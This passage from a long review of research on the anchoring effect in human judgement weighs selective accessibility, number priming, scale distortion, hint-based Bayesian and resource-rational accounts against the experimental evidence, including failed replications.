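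Grau and Bohner argued that people recall facts that fit their own answer to the comparative question, not facts that fit the anchor. Only 3 of the 2,650 estimates in their first study equalled the anchor, which would be odd if people had been testing whether the anchor was correct. The anchoring effect was also very large when students had answered "higher" to a high anchor or "lower" to a low one, and absent on average otherwise.

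This last comparison is misleading, because 97% of the estimates agreed with the student's earlier answer. Students who said "higher than the high anchor" usually gave estimates above it, and those who said "lower than the low anchor" usually gave estimates below it, so these two groups would be far apart even if anchors had no influence. Sorting estimates by the earlier answer has the opposite effect on the rest, because it removes the highest estimates from the high-anchor condition and the lowest from the low-anchor condition. If guesses followed a bell-shaped curve and anchors one standard deviation above and below the mean had no influence, the remaining high-anchor estimates would average about 0.6 standard deviations below the low-anchor ones, but they averaged 0.39 standard deviations above. The anchors therefore seem to have influenced these answers too, and the study does not show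 whether people recalled facts to fit the anchor or to fit their answer.

### The 1997 experiments

If an anchor works by bringing facts to mind, its effect should depend on whether those facts are relevant to the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students at the University of Würzburg. Each student answered a pair of questions about either the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin or Cologne Cathedral. Some compared a dimension with the anchor and then estimated that same dimension, such as the height of the gate. Others compared one dimension with the anchor and estimated another, such as its height and then its width. Strack and Mussweiler told the students that the anchors were random.

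When both questions concerned the same dimension of the gate, the average estimate was 82.5 metres after an anchor of 150 metres and 30.0 metres after an anchor of 25. When the questions concerned different dimensions, the averages were 45.0 and 32.3 metres. For the cathedral, with anchors of 320 and 60 metres, changing the dimension reduced the gap between the average estimates from 184 metres to 4. The numbers and the unit were the same in both conditions, so lingering memory of a number cannot explain the difference. However, each of these averages came from only four people, and the experiment did not measure what anyone recalled.

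In a second experiment, 32 students at the University of Trier compared the winter temperature of the Antarctic with −20 °C or −50 °C, then estimated the temperature of either the Antarctic or Hawaii. They also answered a similar pair of questions about the birth years of Aristotle and Immanuel Kant. Estimates for the Antarctic followed the anchor, averaging −38.8 °C after the high one and −51.5 °C after the low one. Estimates for Hawaii moved slightly the other way, from 22.3 °C after the high anchor to 23.3 °C after the low one. Strack and Mussweiler called this a contrast effect. Facts about the Antarctic do not describe Hawaii, so people use them as a standard of comparison, and Hawaii seems warmer next to a colder Antarctic.

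The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant, but Strack and Mussweiler did not report a separate test of the reversal, which was one degree for Hawaii. The safer conclusion is that the usual effect disappeared when the object changed.

The third experiment measured response times. Sixty-seven students answered eight critical questions on a computer, some with plausible anchors and some with absurd ones, such as 45,000 kilometres for the length of the German river Elbe or 1215 for the year of Albert Einstein's first visit to the United States. Strack and Mussweiler reasoned that a plausible anchor forces people to think about the object itself, so they should answer the comparative question slowly and then the absolute one quickly. They expected the reverse for absurd anchors.

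The results fitted this prediction. Typical response times for the comparative question, converted back from the published logarithms, were about 7.2 seconds with plausible anchors and 6.5 with absurd ones. For the absolute question, they were about 4.4 seconds with plausible anchors and 6.6 with absurd ones. With plausible anchors, people who took longer on the comparative question tended to answer the absolute question faster, although the correlation was weak (−.21).

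These times suggest that people start working on their estimate while they answer the comparative question. They do not show that this work is biased toward the anchor, since recalling a balanced set of facts would save just as much time. Absurd anchors also moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones, although on this account they should bring few facts about the object to mind. The model needed an extra process to explain their effect.

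### Evidence about what people recall

Mussweiler and Strack then looked for evidence of the recalled facts. They used a task in which people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a word. People recognise a word faster if something related to it is already on their mind. In one study, which Chapman and Johnson describe, participants first said whether the average annual temperature in Germany is higher or lower than a given number, either 5 °C or 20 °C. Those given 5 °C were quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow", and those given 20 °C were quicker with words such as "hot" and "sun".

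A similar study asked about the average price of a German car, with anchors of 20,000 and 40,000 marks. According to *Anchoring effect*, people responded faster to words linked to expensive cars, such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", after the high anchor, and to words linked to cheap cars, such as "VW", after the low one. The study comes from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000), which concluded from five studies that plausible anchors bring to mind knowledge about the object itself and implausible anchors only knowledge about its general category. In another of their studies, people who compared their own general knowledge with a high anchor more easily thought of themselves as knowledgeable, but did not more easily think the same of someone close to them.

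Mussweiler and Strack (1999) provide the most direct evidence in *Hypothesis-consistent testing and semantic priming in the anchoring paradigm*. They asked people whether, for example, the Elbe was longer or shorter than an anchor value, and then had them list whatever came to mind about the river. People given a high anchor tended to list thoughts that implied a long river, while those given a low anchor tended to list thoughts that implied a short one.

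Selective accessibility predicts this, but the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. If the anchor had already given people the impression of a long river in some other way, they would probably list thoughts that matched that impression. The recognition studies have a similar weakness, because a person who has just considered 20 °C as an average temperature may be thinking of warmth without having recalled any facts about Germany.

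### Prompting people to think of other facts

Chapman and Johnson, who had arrived at a similar theory, tested whether changing what people recalled would change anchoring. If people naturally attend to what the object and the anchor have in common, asking them to do so should not change the effect, but asking them to think about how the two differ should weaken it.

In their first experiment, 24 students compared apartments on distance to campus, appearance and safety. The anchor was a very good or very bad apartment for which each student had already named a rent (about $434 and $126 on average). Before pricing a new apartment, one group named the feature on which it was most similar to the anchor, another group named the feature on which it was most different, and a control group named the feature that was neither. The anchor influenced the rents in the control and similarity groups. In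 the difference group, its influence was about a quarter as large as in the control group and not statistically significant.

The students had to move a cursor over a box to read each description, so the computer recorded what they attended to. The control group looked at the new apartment's best feature for an average of 1.61 seconds with a good anchor apartment and 1.32 seconds with a bad one. The similarity group showed the same pattern, but the difference group looked for 1.32 seconds with a good anchor and 2.05 seconds with a bad one. This is rare evidence that an anchor directs attention, although it comes from groups of about eight people.

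The second experiment used ordinary numerical anchors. In the spring of 1993, students judged whether the chance that American troops would be sent to fight in the former Yugoslavia within a year was above or below an anchor of either 30% or 70%. Some then wrote down a reason that fitted the anchor, some wrote a reason that went against it, and some wrote no reason. The average estimates of the two anchor groups were 24 percentage points apart without a reason, 17 after a fitting reason and 6 after an opposing one.

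A fourth experiment replaced these anchors with the last two digits of each student's social security number, read as a percentage, and asked for the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. The correlation between the digits and the estimates was .45 without a reason, .36 with a reason that fit the anchor and .20 with one that opposed it. Chapman and Johnson had already found, in their third experiment, that prices for a lottery ticket followed numbers built from social security numbers. Some students thought even these numbers were informative, but this belief did not account for the effect.

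Asking people for reasons against the anchor fairly consistently reduces anchoring, which fits older evidence that asking people to "consider the opposite" reduces other biases in judgement. But this reduction does not show what caused the anchoring. Writing down a reason why troops will not go to Yugoslavia should lower an estimate that a high anchor has raised, however the anchor raised it. Asking for reasons that fit the anchor changed nothing, and this result bears more directly on the theory. Chapman and Johnson took it as a sign that people were already thinking of such reasons. They also pointed out that if people treated the anchor as a hint from the experimenter, asking for fitting reasons should have strengthened the hint.

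But groups this small provide only weak evidence of "no change". In all three experiments, the anchoring effect was somewhat smaller when people were prompted for reasons that fit the anchor than when they got no prompt, so stopping to think of any reason may have reduced anchoring a little.

If anchors work by selecting from the facts in a person's mind, people with more relevant facts at hand should be more influenced by them. The fifth experiment tested this prediction. Some students listed things they did that helped or harmed their health, while others listed things they did that protected them from crime or exposed them to it. Later they estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer in the next ten years and how many people in Chicago would be victims of property crime in the next year. The health group showed more anchoring on the health question than the crime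 group did. The crime group showed more anchoring on the crime question, but that difference was not significant.

### Failures to find the recalled facts

Later experiments weakened the case for selective accessibility. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated an existing test four times and did not find the result they had chosen as a "signature" of the mechanism. A fifth experiment with a different method also found no evidence for the account. The FORRT atlas lists their paper as a failed replication of *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, the article that contains the car-price study.

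Harris and colleagues called the robustness of anchoring remarkable, but they concluded that the theoretical basis of some earlier tests was shaky and advised researchers to stop using them as evidence for or against selective accessibility. This advice limits the damage that failed tests do to the theory, but it also removes some of the theory's best support.

In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Štěpán Bahník asked people to compare something with an anchor and then name an example from the same category. If a high anchor brings high values to mind, people who have seen one should name examples with higher values. Someone who has considered a high car price, for instance, might think of a Mercedes. But the examples people named were no closer to the anchor than expected by chance. People who named examples with higher values did, however, give higher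 estimates.

Bahník concluded that people base their estimates on the information that comes to mind, but that the anchor does not determine what comes to mind. This supports the second step of the account and contradicts the first. The support is tentative, because people who believe that cars are expensive will both name expensive cars and give high estimates. Defenders can reply that one example is a small sample of what a person has in mind, and that an example was the wrong thing to ask for, since Mussweiler and Strack held that plausible anchors call up knowledge about the object, not its category.

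### Overlapping information

Not all of Bahník's results go against the theory. In 2016 he and Strack published three online experiments, each with just over 600 participants, that tested the unusual prediction that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only facts people would have thought of anyway. They asked, for example, whether the average new car costs more or less than $1,000, and then what an average new *small city* car costs. The low anchor should make people think of small, cheap cars, but the second question does that by itself. An anchor of $100,000 should make them think of luxury cars, which they would otherwise have ignored.

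The next experiment applied the same logic to New York's annual temperature. It used anchors of −4 °F and 102 °F, followed by a question about either winter or summer. The table gives average estimates, excluding the highest and lowest fifth of answers.

| Estimate | No anchor | After low anchor | After high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a new small city car | $17,157 | $17,923 | $21,354 |
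| Winter temperature in New York | 29.5 °F | 30.4 °F | 35.1 °F |
| Summer temperature in New York | 82.7 °F | 78.4 °F | 81.5 °F |

In each row, only the anchor that should add new facts had a significant effect. Distance could also explain this, because the anchors without an effect were much closer to people's normal estimates. For example, an anchor of $1,000 is about $16,000 below the usual answer, while $100,000 is about $83,000 above it. Bahník and Strack tried to adjust for distance statistically, and the results supported their interpretation for the cars, barely supported it for summer, and did not support it for winter.

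Their third experiment dealt with the objection better. Participants who compared New York's *annual* temperature with 102 °F then gave an average summer estimate of 82.4 °F, almost the same as the 82.2 °F of people who saw no anchor. Participants who compared its *summer* temperature with 102 °F estimated 85.5 °F. The distance between the anchor and the usual answer was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain why only the second group gave higher estimates. Bahník and Strack mention another possibility, that thinking about the whole year acts as a second, lower anchor and cancels the first. None of the experiments measured what people recalled, but their design leaves fewer easy alternative explanations than the response times do.

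### The remaining defence

Röseler and colleagues, who ran the time-pressure studies, consider selective accessibility falsified. Its defenders can answer that an anchor has a lasting influence on estimates of the particular thing people compared with it. In Bahník's *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale before they estimated anything. Each anchor still influenced the estimate for its own object. Selective accessibility could explain this because the recalled facts are about a particular object, whereas a general change in how people use numbers would not be tied to any one object.

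Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) make a similar case in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, using eight experiments with 3,299 people. They used anchors to change people's beliefs, for instance about how much the average household gives to charity, and see how those beliefs affect decisions. The anchors changed the intended belief without similar effects on other beliefs, and the change was still detectable in a follow-up that began five days after the original round ended. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues take both findings as support for selective accessibility.

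These participants may have remembered the estimate they gave in the first session, so the delay is weaker evidence than it seems. A 2001 study by Mussweiler avoided this problem by putting a week between the comparative question and the absolute one. People had no earlier estimate to remember, and the anchor still affected their estimates, though they could have remembered whether they had answered "higher" or "lower".

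## Number priming and changes in how the scale is used

Two other explanations of anchoring do not rely on recalled facts. According to the number priming account, a number that someone has just seen stays active in memory and is easier to produce, so the next estimate tends to be close to it. According to the scale distortion account, the anchor changes how large a pound, a metre or a dollar seems, but not the person's impression of the thing they are judging.

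### Number priming

If anchoring is only number priming, the meaning of the number should not matter. People would not have to compare it with anything, and the number on a shirt should work as well as a plausible price. In support of this account, Wong and Kwong reported in 2000 that an anchor of 7,300 m led to higher estimates than an anchor of 7.3 km, although the distance is the same. The Brandenburg Gate experiment is evidence against it, because the same number lost most of its effect when it referred to a different dimension of the gate.

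Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, coined the term "basic anchoring" for the influence of an uninformative number that people never compare with the quantity they are estimating. They reported the effect in five studies, but only when people paid enough attention to the number. That would explain why five pages of computations raised later estimates of cancer rates and one page did not. They also argued that people who know where a number came from often try to resist it and overcorrect. Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008), in *Anchors aweigh*, proposed a looser version called magnitude priming. In their account, the anchor activates a general sense of large or small, which can carry over from one kind of stimulus to another.

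A stricter test uses numbers that just happen to be in view. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported three such studies. In one, people saw a picture of a college football player and judged how likely he was to tackle the opposing quarterback in a playoff game. They thought a tackle was more likely when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. People were also willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Critcher and Gilovich wanted to show that the effect exists and did not try to identify its mechanism.

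The second Many Labs project, published in 2018, repeated one of these studies with a large sample and found almost no effect (d = 0.04, according to Replication Index's 2021 blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*). With an effect of that size, the average person who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than about 52% of those who saw the low one.

Most earlier published studies had reported an effect, and a meta-analysis that tried to correct for unpublished failures still estimated it at d = 0.40. Replication Index recoded the same studies, added one more, and found that the effects shrank as the samples grew, with a projected effect close to zero for a very large sample. About 73% of the published tests were statistically significant, but the spread of their results suggested that such studies should reach significance only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% by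 chance alone. The 6% estimate is uncertain (it could be as high as 26%), and the recoding involved judgement calls.

A separate team, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, reached the same conclusion in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020). They ran three studies of price estimates with Critcher and Gilovich's method and found no significant effect of incidental numbers. The standard anchoring task did produce a robust effect, so careless participants or badly chosen products are unlikely to explain why incidental numbers had no significant effect.

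### Numbers too brief to see

Subliminal anchors, numbers shown too briefly for people to notice, would be the purest case of number priming, since nobody can compare a quantity with a number they have not noticed. Two teams reported such effects, but under conflicting conditions. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) told people to concentrate and take their time while a number, hidden among symbols, flashed ten times for 33 milliseconds. Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006) showed the number for 17 milliseconds and found an effect only when people had to answer quickly.

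Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, repeated both experiments. In the first, 165 people estimated the price of a middle-class car after flashes of either 10,000 or 40,000. The average estimate was €19,374 after the high number and €24,385 after the low one, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. When told about the flashes afterwards, participants picked the right number in 5.7 of 10 trials on average, so some of them could evidently see it. This makes the study a poor test of subliminal perception, but a partly visible number should be a stronger prime, unless participants noticed it and overcorrected.

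The second replication avoided much of this problem by using the shorter flash. After a flash of 10 or 90, 170 people estimated the probability that a lung plague would return to India within a year. The average estimates were 18.0% and 20.2% under time pressure, and 17.8% and 22.2% without it. Neither difference was significant. Pooling the two replications, Röseler and colleagues put the effect between d = −0.21 and d = 0.22, well short of the average of 0.69 that Mussweiler and Englich had found, though a very small effect remains possible. They also point out that the three critical results in the original papers had p-values of .025, .041 and .050. Three results just inside the conventional limit are improbable whether or not an effect exists, and suggest chance or selective reporting.

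One weakness of tests that use incidental or subliminal numbers is that people may hardly attend to the numbers. In *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) made sure that people did by showing Japanese adults a blurred "150" or "25" and asking what the number was before asking for the average weight of Czechs. The median estimate was 68 kg after 150 and 65 kg after 25 in one experiment, and 60 and 65 kg in a repeat. Comparing Czechs with "a very heavy person" or "a very light person", without a number, made no difference either. Only combining the number and the description had a clear effect. When people saw "a very heavy person 150 (kg)" or "a very light person 25 (kg)", the medians for Czech men were 72.5 and 60 kg. With about 30 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of the number alone, but the contrast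 with the combined version is clear.

### The price of the previous car

One set of field data, from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, seems to go against the null results. The price of one car predicted the price of the next. Replication Index lists the study as one of five on incidental anchors whose results stay significant under a stricter threshold, and converts the effect to d = 0.2, a correlation of about 0.09.

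The auctions have one advantage over the laboratory studies in that bidders were spending real money on cars they presumably knew something about. But the previous car was not randomly assigned. If an auction house places similar cars next to each other, or if a crowd is in a generous mood for part of an afternoon, neighbouring prices will be similar even without anchoring. Bidders can also learn from a high price how much others in the room will pay.

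Even if anchoring explains the link, the earlier price is hardly incidental. Unlike a shirt number, it is in the same currency and for the same kind of object, and everyone in the room has just followed it. The auction result therefore gives little support to the claim that any visible number can act as an anchor, and it is closer to the situation scale distortion was proposed to explain.

### Scale distortion

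Frederick and Mochon set out this theory in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012). Suppose a person has a rough impression of how heavy a giraffe is and would normally express it as 1,000 pounds. If the same person has just been thinking about 5 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous by contrast with that number, and too large for the giraffe. The person then chooses a smaller number to express the same impression, so the estimate is closer to the anchor.

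The evidence came from tasks without a comparative question. Estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds changed people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but judging the raccoon on a seven-point scale did not. People who had first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher figures for the giraffe than people who had made no earlier estimate, while those who had estimated the whale's weight in tons did not.

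Selective recall does not easily explain these results. Facts about raccoons are of little use in judging a giraffe's weight, and if thinking of a small animal had made the giraffe seem lighter, the scale on which people judged the small animal should not matter. One way to separate the two accounts is to compare answers on different scales. A changed impression of the giraffe should affect answers on any scale that measures its size, whereas a changed sense of pounds should affect only answers in pounds.

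Mochon and Frederick (2013) later made the same point with prices. People who first said whether a camera costs more or less than $900 estimated its price at $376 on average, compared with $164 for those asked about $6. Other participants compared the camera with a washing machine or a pack of batteries, which cost roughly $900 and $6. Their average estimates, $189 and $158, did not differ significantly. If comparing brings matching facts to mind, the washing machine should have made people think of expensive cameras, but only stated numbers had an effect.

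### Estimates that cross scales

Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, suspected that anchors on one scale had not affected estimates on another because participants had not been asked a comparative question. They asked 835 people to estimate a giraffe's weight in pounds. Some had first estimated an elephant's weight, in pounds or in tons, and some of these had also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant.

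| What people did before estimating the giraffe | Average estimate, pounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,131 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds, then compared the two animals | 1,593 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons, then compared the two animals | 1,588 |

Without the comparison, the pattern matched Frederick and Mochon's, and tons had no effect. With the comparison, tons had as much effect as pounds. Number priming predicts the opposite, because the median guess for the elephant was 3 tons and 3 is a very small number. The result for tons depends on excluding five people who put the giraffe below 10 pounds, but they were probably still answering in tons.

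A defender of scale distortion can say that people converted tons into pounds to compare the animals, and that the converted figure then distorted the scale. To make conversion harder, Harris and Speekenbrink had people estimate a wolf's weight in pounds, say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimate the giraffe's height in feet. Their average height estimate was 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet among people who estimated only the height.

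The next experiment weakens this evidence that the anchor changed people's idea of the giraffe rather than how they used the scale. Spinning reels produced a supposedly random weight, about 100 or about 4,000 pounds, for people to compare with the giraffe's. The low number lowered the average height estimate from 17.1 to 15.3 feet. The high number should have raised it but lowered it to 15.7 feet. Harris and Speekenbrink suggest that 4,000 pounds may have been extreme enough to push estimates away from it. A simpler explanation is that answering any question about a giraffe's weight makes people guess a lower height, perhaps because it makes them more careful. The wolf experiment had no high anchor, so it cannot rule this out.

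Their last experiment used a mock credit card bill of $1,937.28. People who did not pay in full offered $340 on average when the bill showed no minimum payment, $221 when it showed a minimum of $38.74, and $232 when it showed the same minimum as 2% of the balance. Stating the minimum on a different scale reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. The result does little to distinguish between the theories, since people can easily convert 2% of a visible balance into dollars.

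### Anchors for things in plain view

Anchoring can also be studied with visual judgements, where the evidence is in front of people and they have few facts to recall. Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, had 144 Swedish students estimate the ages of men in photographs and the number of items in glass containers, such as 663 pieces of macaroni. The students also answered general-knowledge questions. The anchors were always 70% and 130% of the true value.

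For the containers, estimates averaged 60% of the true number after a low anchor and 80% after a high one, so the gap between them was about a third of the gap between the anchors. The averages for ages were 93% and 110%, a gap 28% as large as the anchors', and those for general knowledge were 74% and 117%, a gap 72% as large. Langeborg and Eriksson argue that selective accessibility cannot explain the container results, because there are no facts about a heap of macaroni to bring to mind. Defenders of that account could answer that a person checking whether a jar might hold 862 pieces looks harder at its crowded parts. Chapman and Johnson's cursor records similarly showed that the anchor changed which details people looked at.

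Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2023), in *Perceptual anchoring effects*, tested whether an anchor changes what people see or only the answers they give. Seventy-five students each judged 343 pictures, estimating, for example, what percentage of the flowers were blue. Both the true percentages and the anchors ranged from 20 to 80. Because every student saw every combination, the researchers could fit a curve for each person and each anchor and split the effect into bias (a shift of all the answers up or down) and sensitivity (how well the answers distinguish one true percentage from another).

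If an anchor only changed how people use numbers, it should mostly produce bias, and bias made up by far the larger part of the effect. Sensitivity also changed, which Garcia-Marques and Fernandes take as a sign that anchors do more than shift responses. Higher anchors made students less sensitive when they said whether the percentage was above or below the anchor, while moderate anchors made them less sensitive when they typed an estimate. An anchor that stretched part of the percentage scale more than the rest could also flatten the curve for typed estimates, so the sensitivity result does not rule out scale distortion.

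Perceptual anchoring can occur without numbers. LeBoeuf and Shafir had people match a length, a weight or a loudness by increasing a small physical starting value or reducing a large one, and people stopped too close to the starting value. Neither number priming nor a change in how people use a scale such as pounds can explain this result, which LeBoeuf and Shafir attributed to insufficient adjustment.

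### Other numbers in between

Any distortion of the scale should be brief. If 5 pounds makes 1,000 pounds seem huge, thinking about 50,000 pounds a moment later should undo that, whereas the effect of recalling facts about an object should last. A second way to tell the accounts apart is therefore to present other numbers from the same scale between the anchor and the estimate, as Bahník did with the thirteen objects already described.

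Each of the 512 participants compared an object with an anchor between 1 and 1,000 metres, answered twelve other questions in metres, and then estimated the object's size. The intervening numbers should have eliminated any number priming, but estimates were about 234 metres higher when the object's own anchor was 1,000 than when it was 1. If the scale was distorted, the main influence should have been the number people had written down just before, for a different object. Moving that number by 1,000 metres changed the next estimate by only about 35 metres, and this effect was uncertain.

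Bahník acknowledges some ways that scale distortion could still account for the results. Participants may have recalled their anchors when they made the estimates. They may also have settled on an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was still distorted, and remembered it. In Garcia-Marques and Fernandes's study, participants were quickest to estimate the pictures that they had taken longest to compare with the anchor, which hints at such early estimates.

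Another defence is that each kind of object has its own scale. Mochon and Frederick hold that an anchor carries over only between similar things, so judging a raccoon affects a later judgement of a giraffe, whereas judging a tricycle does not. But Bahník's list included the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and the Great Pyramid, all judged by height. If those are too different to share a scale, the theory applies to very few cases.

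The tests so far favour selective recall for the standard task, where a comparison ties the anchor to one object and the effect persists even after people encounter a dozen other numbers. Scale distortion is a better explanation when one estimate influences the next, as may have happened in the car auctions, though Bahník's data suggest that this effect is small. One result from the standard task also supports scale distortion. Mochon and Frederick found that an anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the price of the camera. Facts recalled about a GPS device should not have had that effect.

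## The anchor as a hint, and the cost of further thought

Moving toward an anchor can be sensible, although the explanations so far all treat it as a mistake. If someone asks a friend whether a neighbour's house sold for more or less than £400,000, the friend will probably guess a price near £400,000, because people rarely ask such a question about a number they picked at random. Even when a number carries no information, it may be reasonable to stay near it if a better answer would take more thought than it is worth. Both ideas have led to accounts of anchoring as rational, or close to it.

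### Suggestions and hints

Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed that the anchor acts as a suggestion. In their account, people consider the number as a possible answer and, in doing so, briefly believe it. The idea follows from the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people must briefly accept a statement to understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Chapman and Johnson note that Jacowitz and Kahneman had no direct evidence for this account.

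A suggestion in this sense can work on people who know the number is meaningless, but a hint works only if people think the number is relevant. The hint account draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation expect each other to say relevant things. A participant might reason that an experimenter would not mention 2,000 miles if the river were 50 miles long.

Kahneman and Knetsch (1993) found a result that helps to separate the two accounts. They asked one group of Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up certain lakes and preserve the fish, and another group whether they would pay $200. The amount influenced estimates of how much the average resident would contribute, but not estimates of the percentage of residents who would pay $100. People who took $200 as a hint that residents are generous should have raised both estimates. A suggested answer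 might affect only the first, because only that question asks for a dollar amount.

### Combining a hint with existing knowledge

Bayesian statistics, which describes how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, provides a rule for how far a hint should move an estimate. Suppose a person's beliefs about a quantity follow a bell-shaped curve. The centre of the curve, called the prior mean, is the person's best guess before the hint, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) expresses how unsure the person is. Suppose also that the person treats the anchor as a rough measurement of the true value, with a variance of its own. The best estimate is then:

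estimate = prior mean + w × (anchor − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the hint)

The weight w is close to 1 when people know little and trust the hint, and close to 0 when they know a lot or distrust it. In an invented example, a person thinks the Mississippi is 800 miles long, with a standard deviation of 400 miles, and expects the errors in the experimenter's numbers to have a standard deviation of 800 miles. The variances are 160,000 and 640,000, so w is 160,000 ÷ 800,000, or 0.2. An anchor of 200 miles lowers the estimate by a fifth of the 600-mile gap, to 680. An anchor of 2,000 miles raises it by a fifth of the 1,200-mile gap, to 1,040. The estimates differ by 360 miles and the anchors by 1,800, so the anchoring index is 360 ÷ 1,800, or 0.2.

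The index always equals w in this model, so a measured index shows how much people would have to trust the hint. For the Mississippi question in the 1995 study, the index was 0.62, and a weight above 0.5 means that people consider the hint more reliable than their own knowledge. The average index across all 15 questions was about 0.48, so the students would have had to trust a number in a question almost as much as their own guess. That is a lot of trust, although it may be reasonable for students who know so little about the subject that they think the Mississippi is 800 miles long.

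The formula predicts that people who know more will anchor less. If the person's standard deviation were 100 miles instead of 400, w would fall to about 0.015, and the 2,000-mile anchor would raise the estimate by only 18 miles. Some evidence fits this prediction. In the 1995 study, the anchoring index was lower on questions where students were more confident. Wilson and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the number of countries in the United Nations resisted the anchor.

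The six studies in *What have I just done?* are less favourable to the idea that anchors work as hints. Participants judged their own recent behaviour, such as how many maths problems they had solved correctly or how many stairs they had just climbed. Anchors still influenced their answers, and the studies found no evidence that self-knowledge weakened the effect. This could still fit the hint explanation, because few people count stairs and participants may have been quite unsure. But the anchors also worked when they were extreme and nonsensical, and an absurd number should be almost useless as a hint.

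The Bayesian account also predicts that a hint will make people more certain, whatever number it gives. In the example, the standard deviation of the person's beliefs would fall from 400 to about 358 miles. Few experiments can check this because researchers have mostly studied how anchors change single estimates (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024, *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*).

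### Numbers that people know to be random

If people know that a number is random, its variance as a hint is effectively infinite, so its weight w is 0 and the estimate should not move. The wheel study seems to contradict this, but Chapman and Johnson point out that participants who suspected the rigging might have thought the numbers were informative.

Chapman and Johnson therefore used numbers that could hardly be hints. In their third experiment, 50 students added 2,000 to the last four digits of their social security number and read the result as dollars and cents. A student whose digits were 3456, for example, would get $54.56. The students considered a lottery ticket with a 17% chance of winning $287.10 and an 83% chance of winning $18.51. They said whether they would sell the ticket for their amount, and then gave the lowest price they would accept. These prices had a correlation of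 .45 with the anchors.

Afterwards, 34% of the students said that the anchor was informative about their own preference and that the experimenters wanted it to influence their price. These students should have anchored most if people anchor because they take the number as a hint, but their prices showed no reliable relationship with the anchor (r = .21). The other students' prices rose with the anchor (r = .54), by about a dollar for every extra dollar.

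This finding counts against the hint account, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 16 students thought the anchor informative, too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the difference between the groups was not quite significant. Chapman and Johnson thought it was probably due to chance. They also suspected that asking whether the number was informative might have given some students the idea that it was.

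Their fourth experiment, about the 1996 presidential election, produced the opposite pattern. Only 15% of the students thought their social security digits were informative about the result, and these students anchored more. Their estimates rose by 0.54 percentage points for each extra point in the anchor, compared with a smaller but still reliable 0.18 among the others. Over half of the students thought the experimenters wanted the number to influence them, but these students did not anchor significantly more than the rest. Believing that a number is informative may therefore strengthen anchoring in some cases, but anchoring does not require that belief.

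*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, found evidence of smaller or no effects when the anchors were random numbers, and experiments on prices that used dice rolls as anchors have found no effect. This suggests that some of the effect in the standard task, where the experimenter gives no reason to think the number is random, comes from people treating it as a hint. The hint account cannot explain why people who say they learned nothing from the number are still anchored, unless they are wrong about their own reasoning.

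### Stopping when more thought is not worth it

Even people who give the anchor no weight as evidence may end up near it because they started there. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2017) argue that stopping adjustment early can be the best use of limited time, which they call "resource-rational". They derived a model of anchoring by asking how a person with limited time and mental capacity should make an estimate.

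The model begins with the person's beliefs about a quantity X, which assign a plausibility to every possible value. The best estimate is the one with the smallest expected error, where the error is the distance from the true value:

best estimate = the value x̂ that minimises E[ |x̂ − X| ]

E is the average over everything the person considers possible. The model assumes that people cannot weigh all possible values at once, so they search for a good one in small mental steps, starting at the anchor. At each step, they think of a random change to the current estimate, equally likely to be upward or downward. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, they adopt it. If it is less plausible, they adopt it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value. For example, if the current estimate is 700 miles and 600 seems half as plausible, they move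 to 600 half of the time and otherwise stay at 700.

Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. After enough steps, it visits each value in proportion to its plausibility, so the starting point no longer matters. After only a few steps, the estimate is still likely to be near the anchor. The plausibility of the values also determines how often people turn back, a rule that the back-and-forth version of insufficient adjustment lacked.

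Each step costs an amount of time, written γ (gamma), and people should take the number of steps that keeps the total of error and time as small as possible:

best number of steps = the t that minimises E[ |estimate after t steps − X| + γ × t ]

The anchor's influence shrinks by roughly a constant proportion with each step. If r is the share that remains after one step, the bias after t steps is at most (anchor − true value) × r^t. When the bias is as large as this limit allows, the average estimate is:

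average estimate = r^t × anchor + (1 − r^t) × true value

This is the same kind of weighted average as in the Bayesian formula, with r^t in place of w, so the anchoring index is r^t. Here the anchor has weight because people start at it and have not finished moving away, whereas in the Bayesian account they move toward it because it is evidence.

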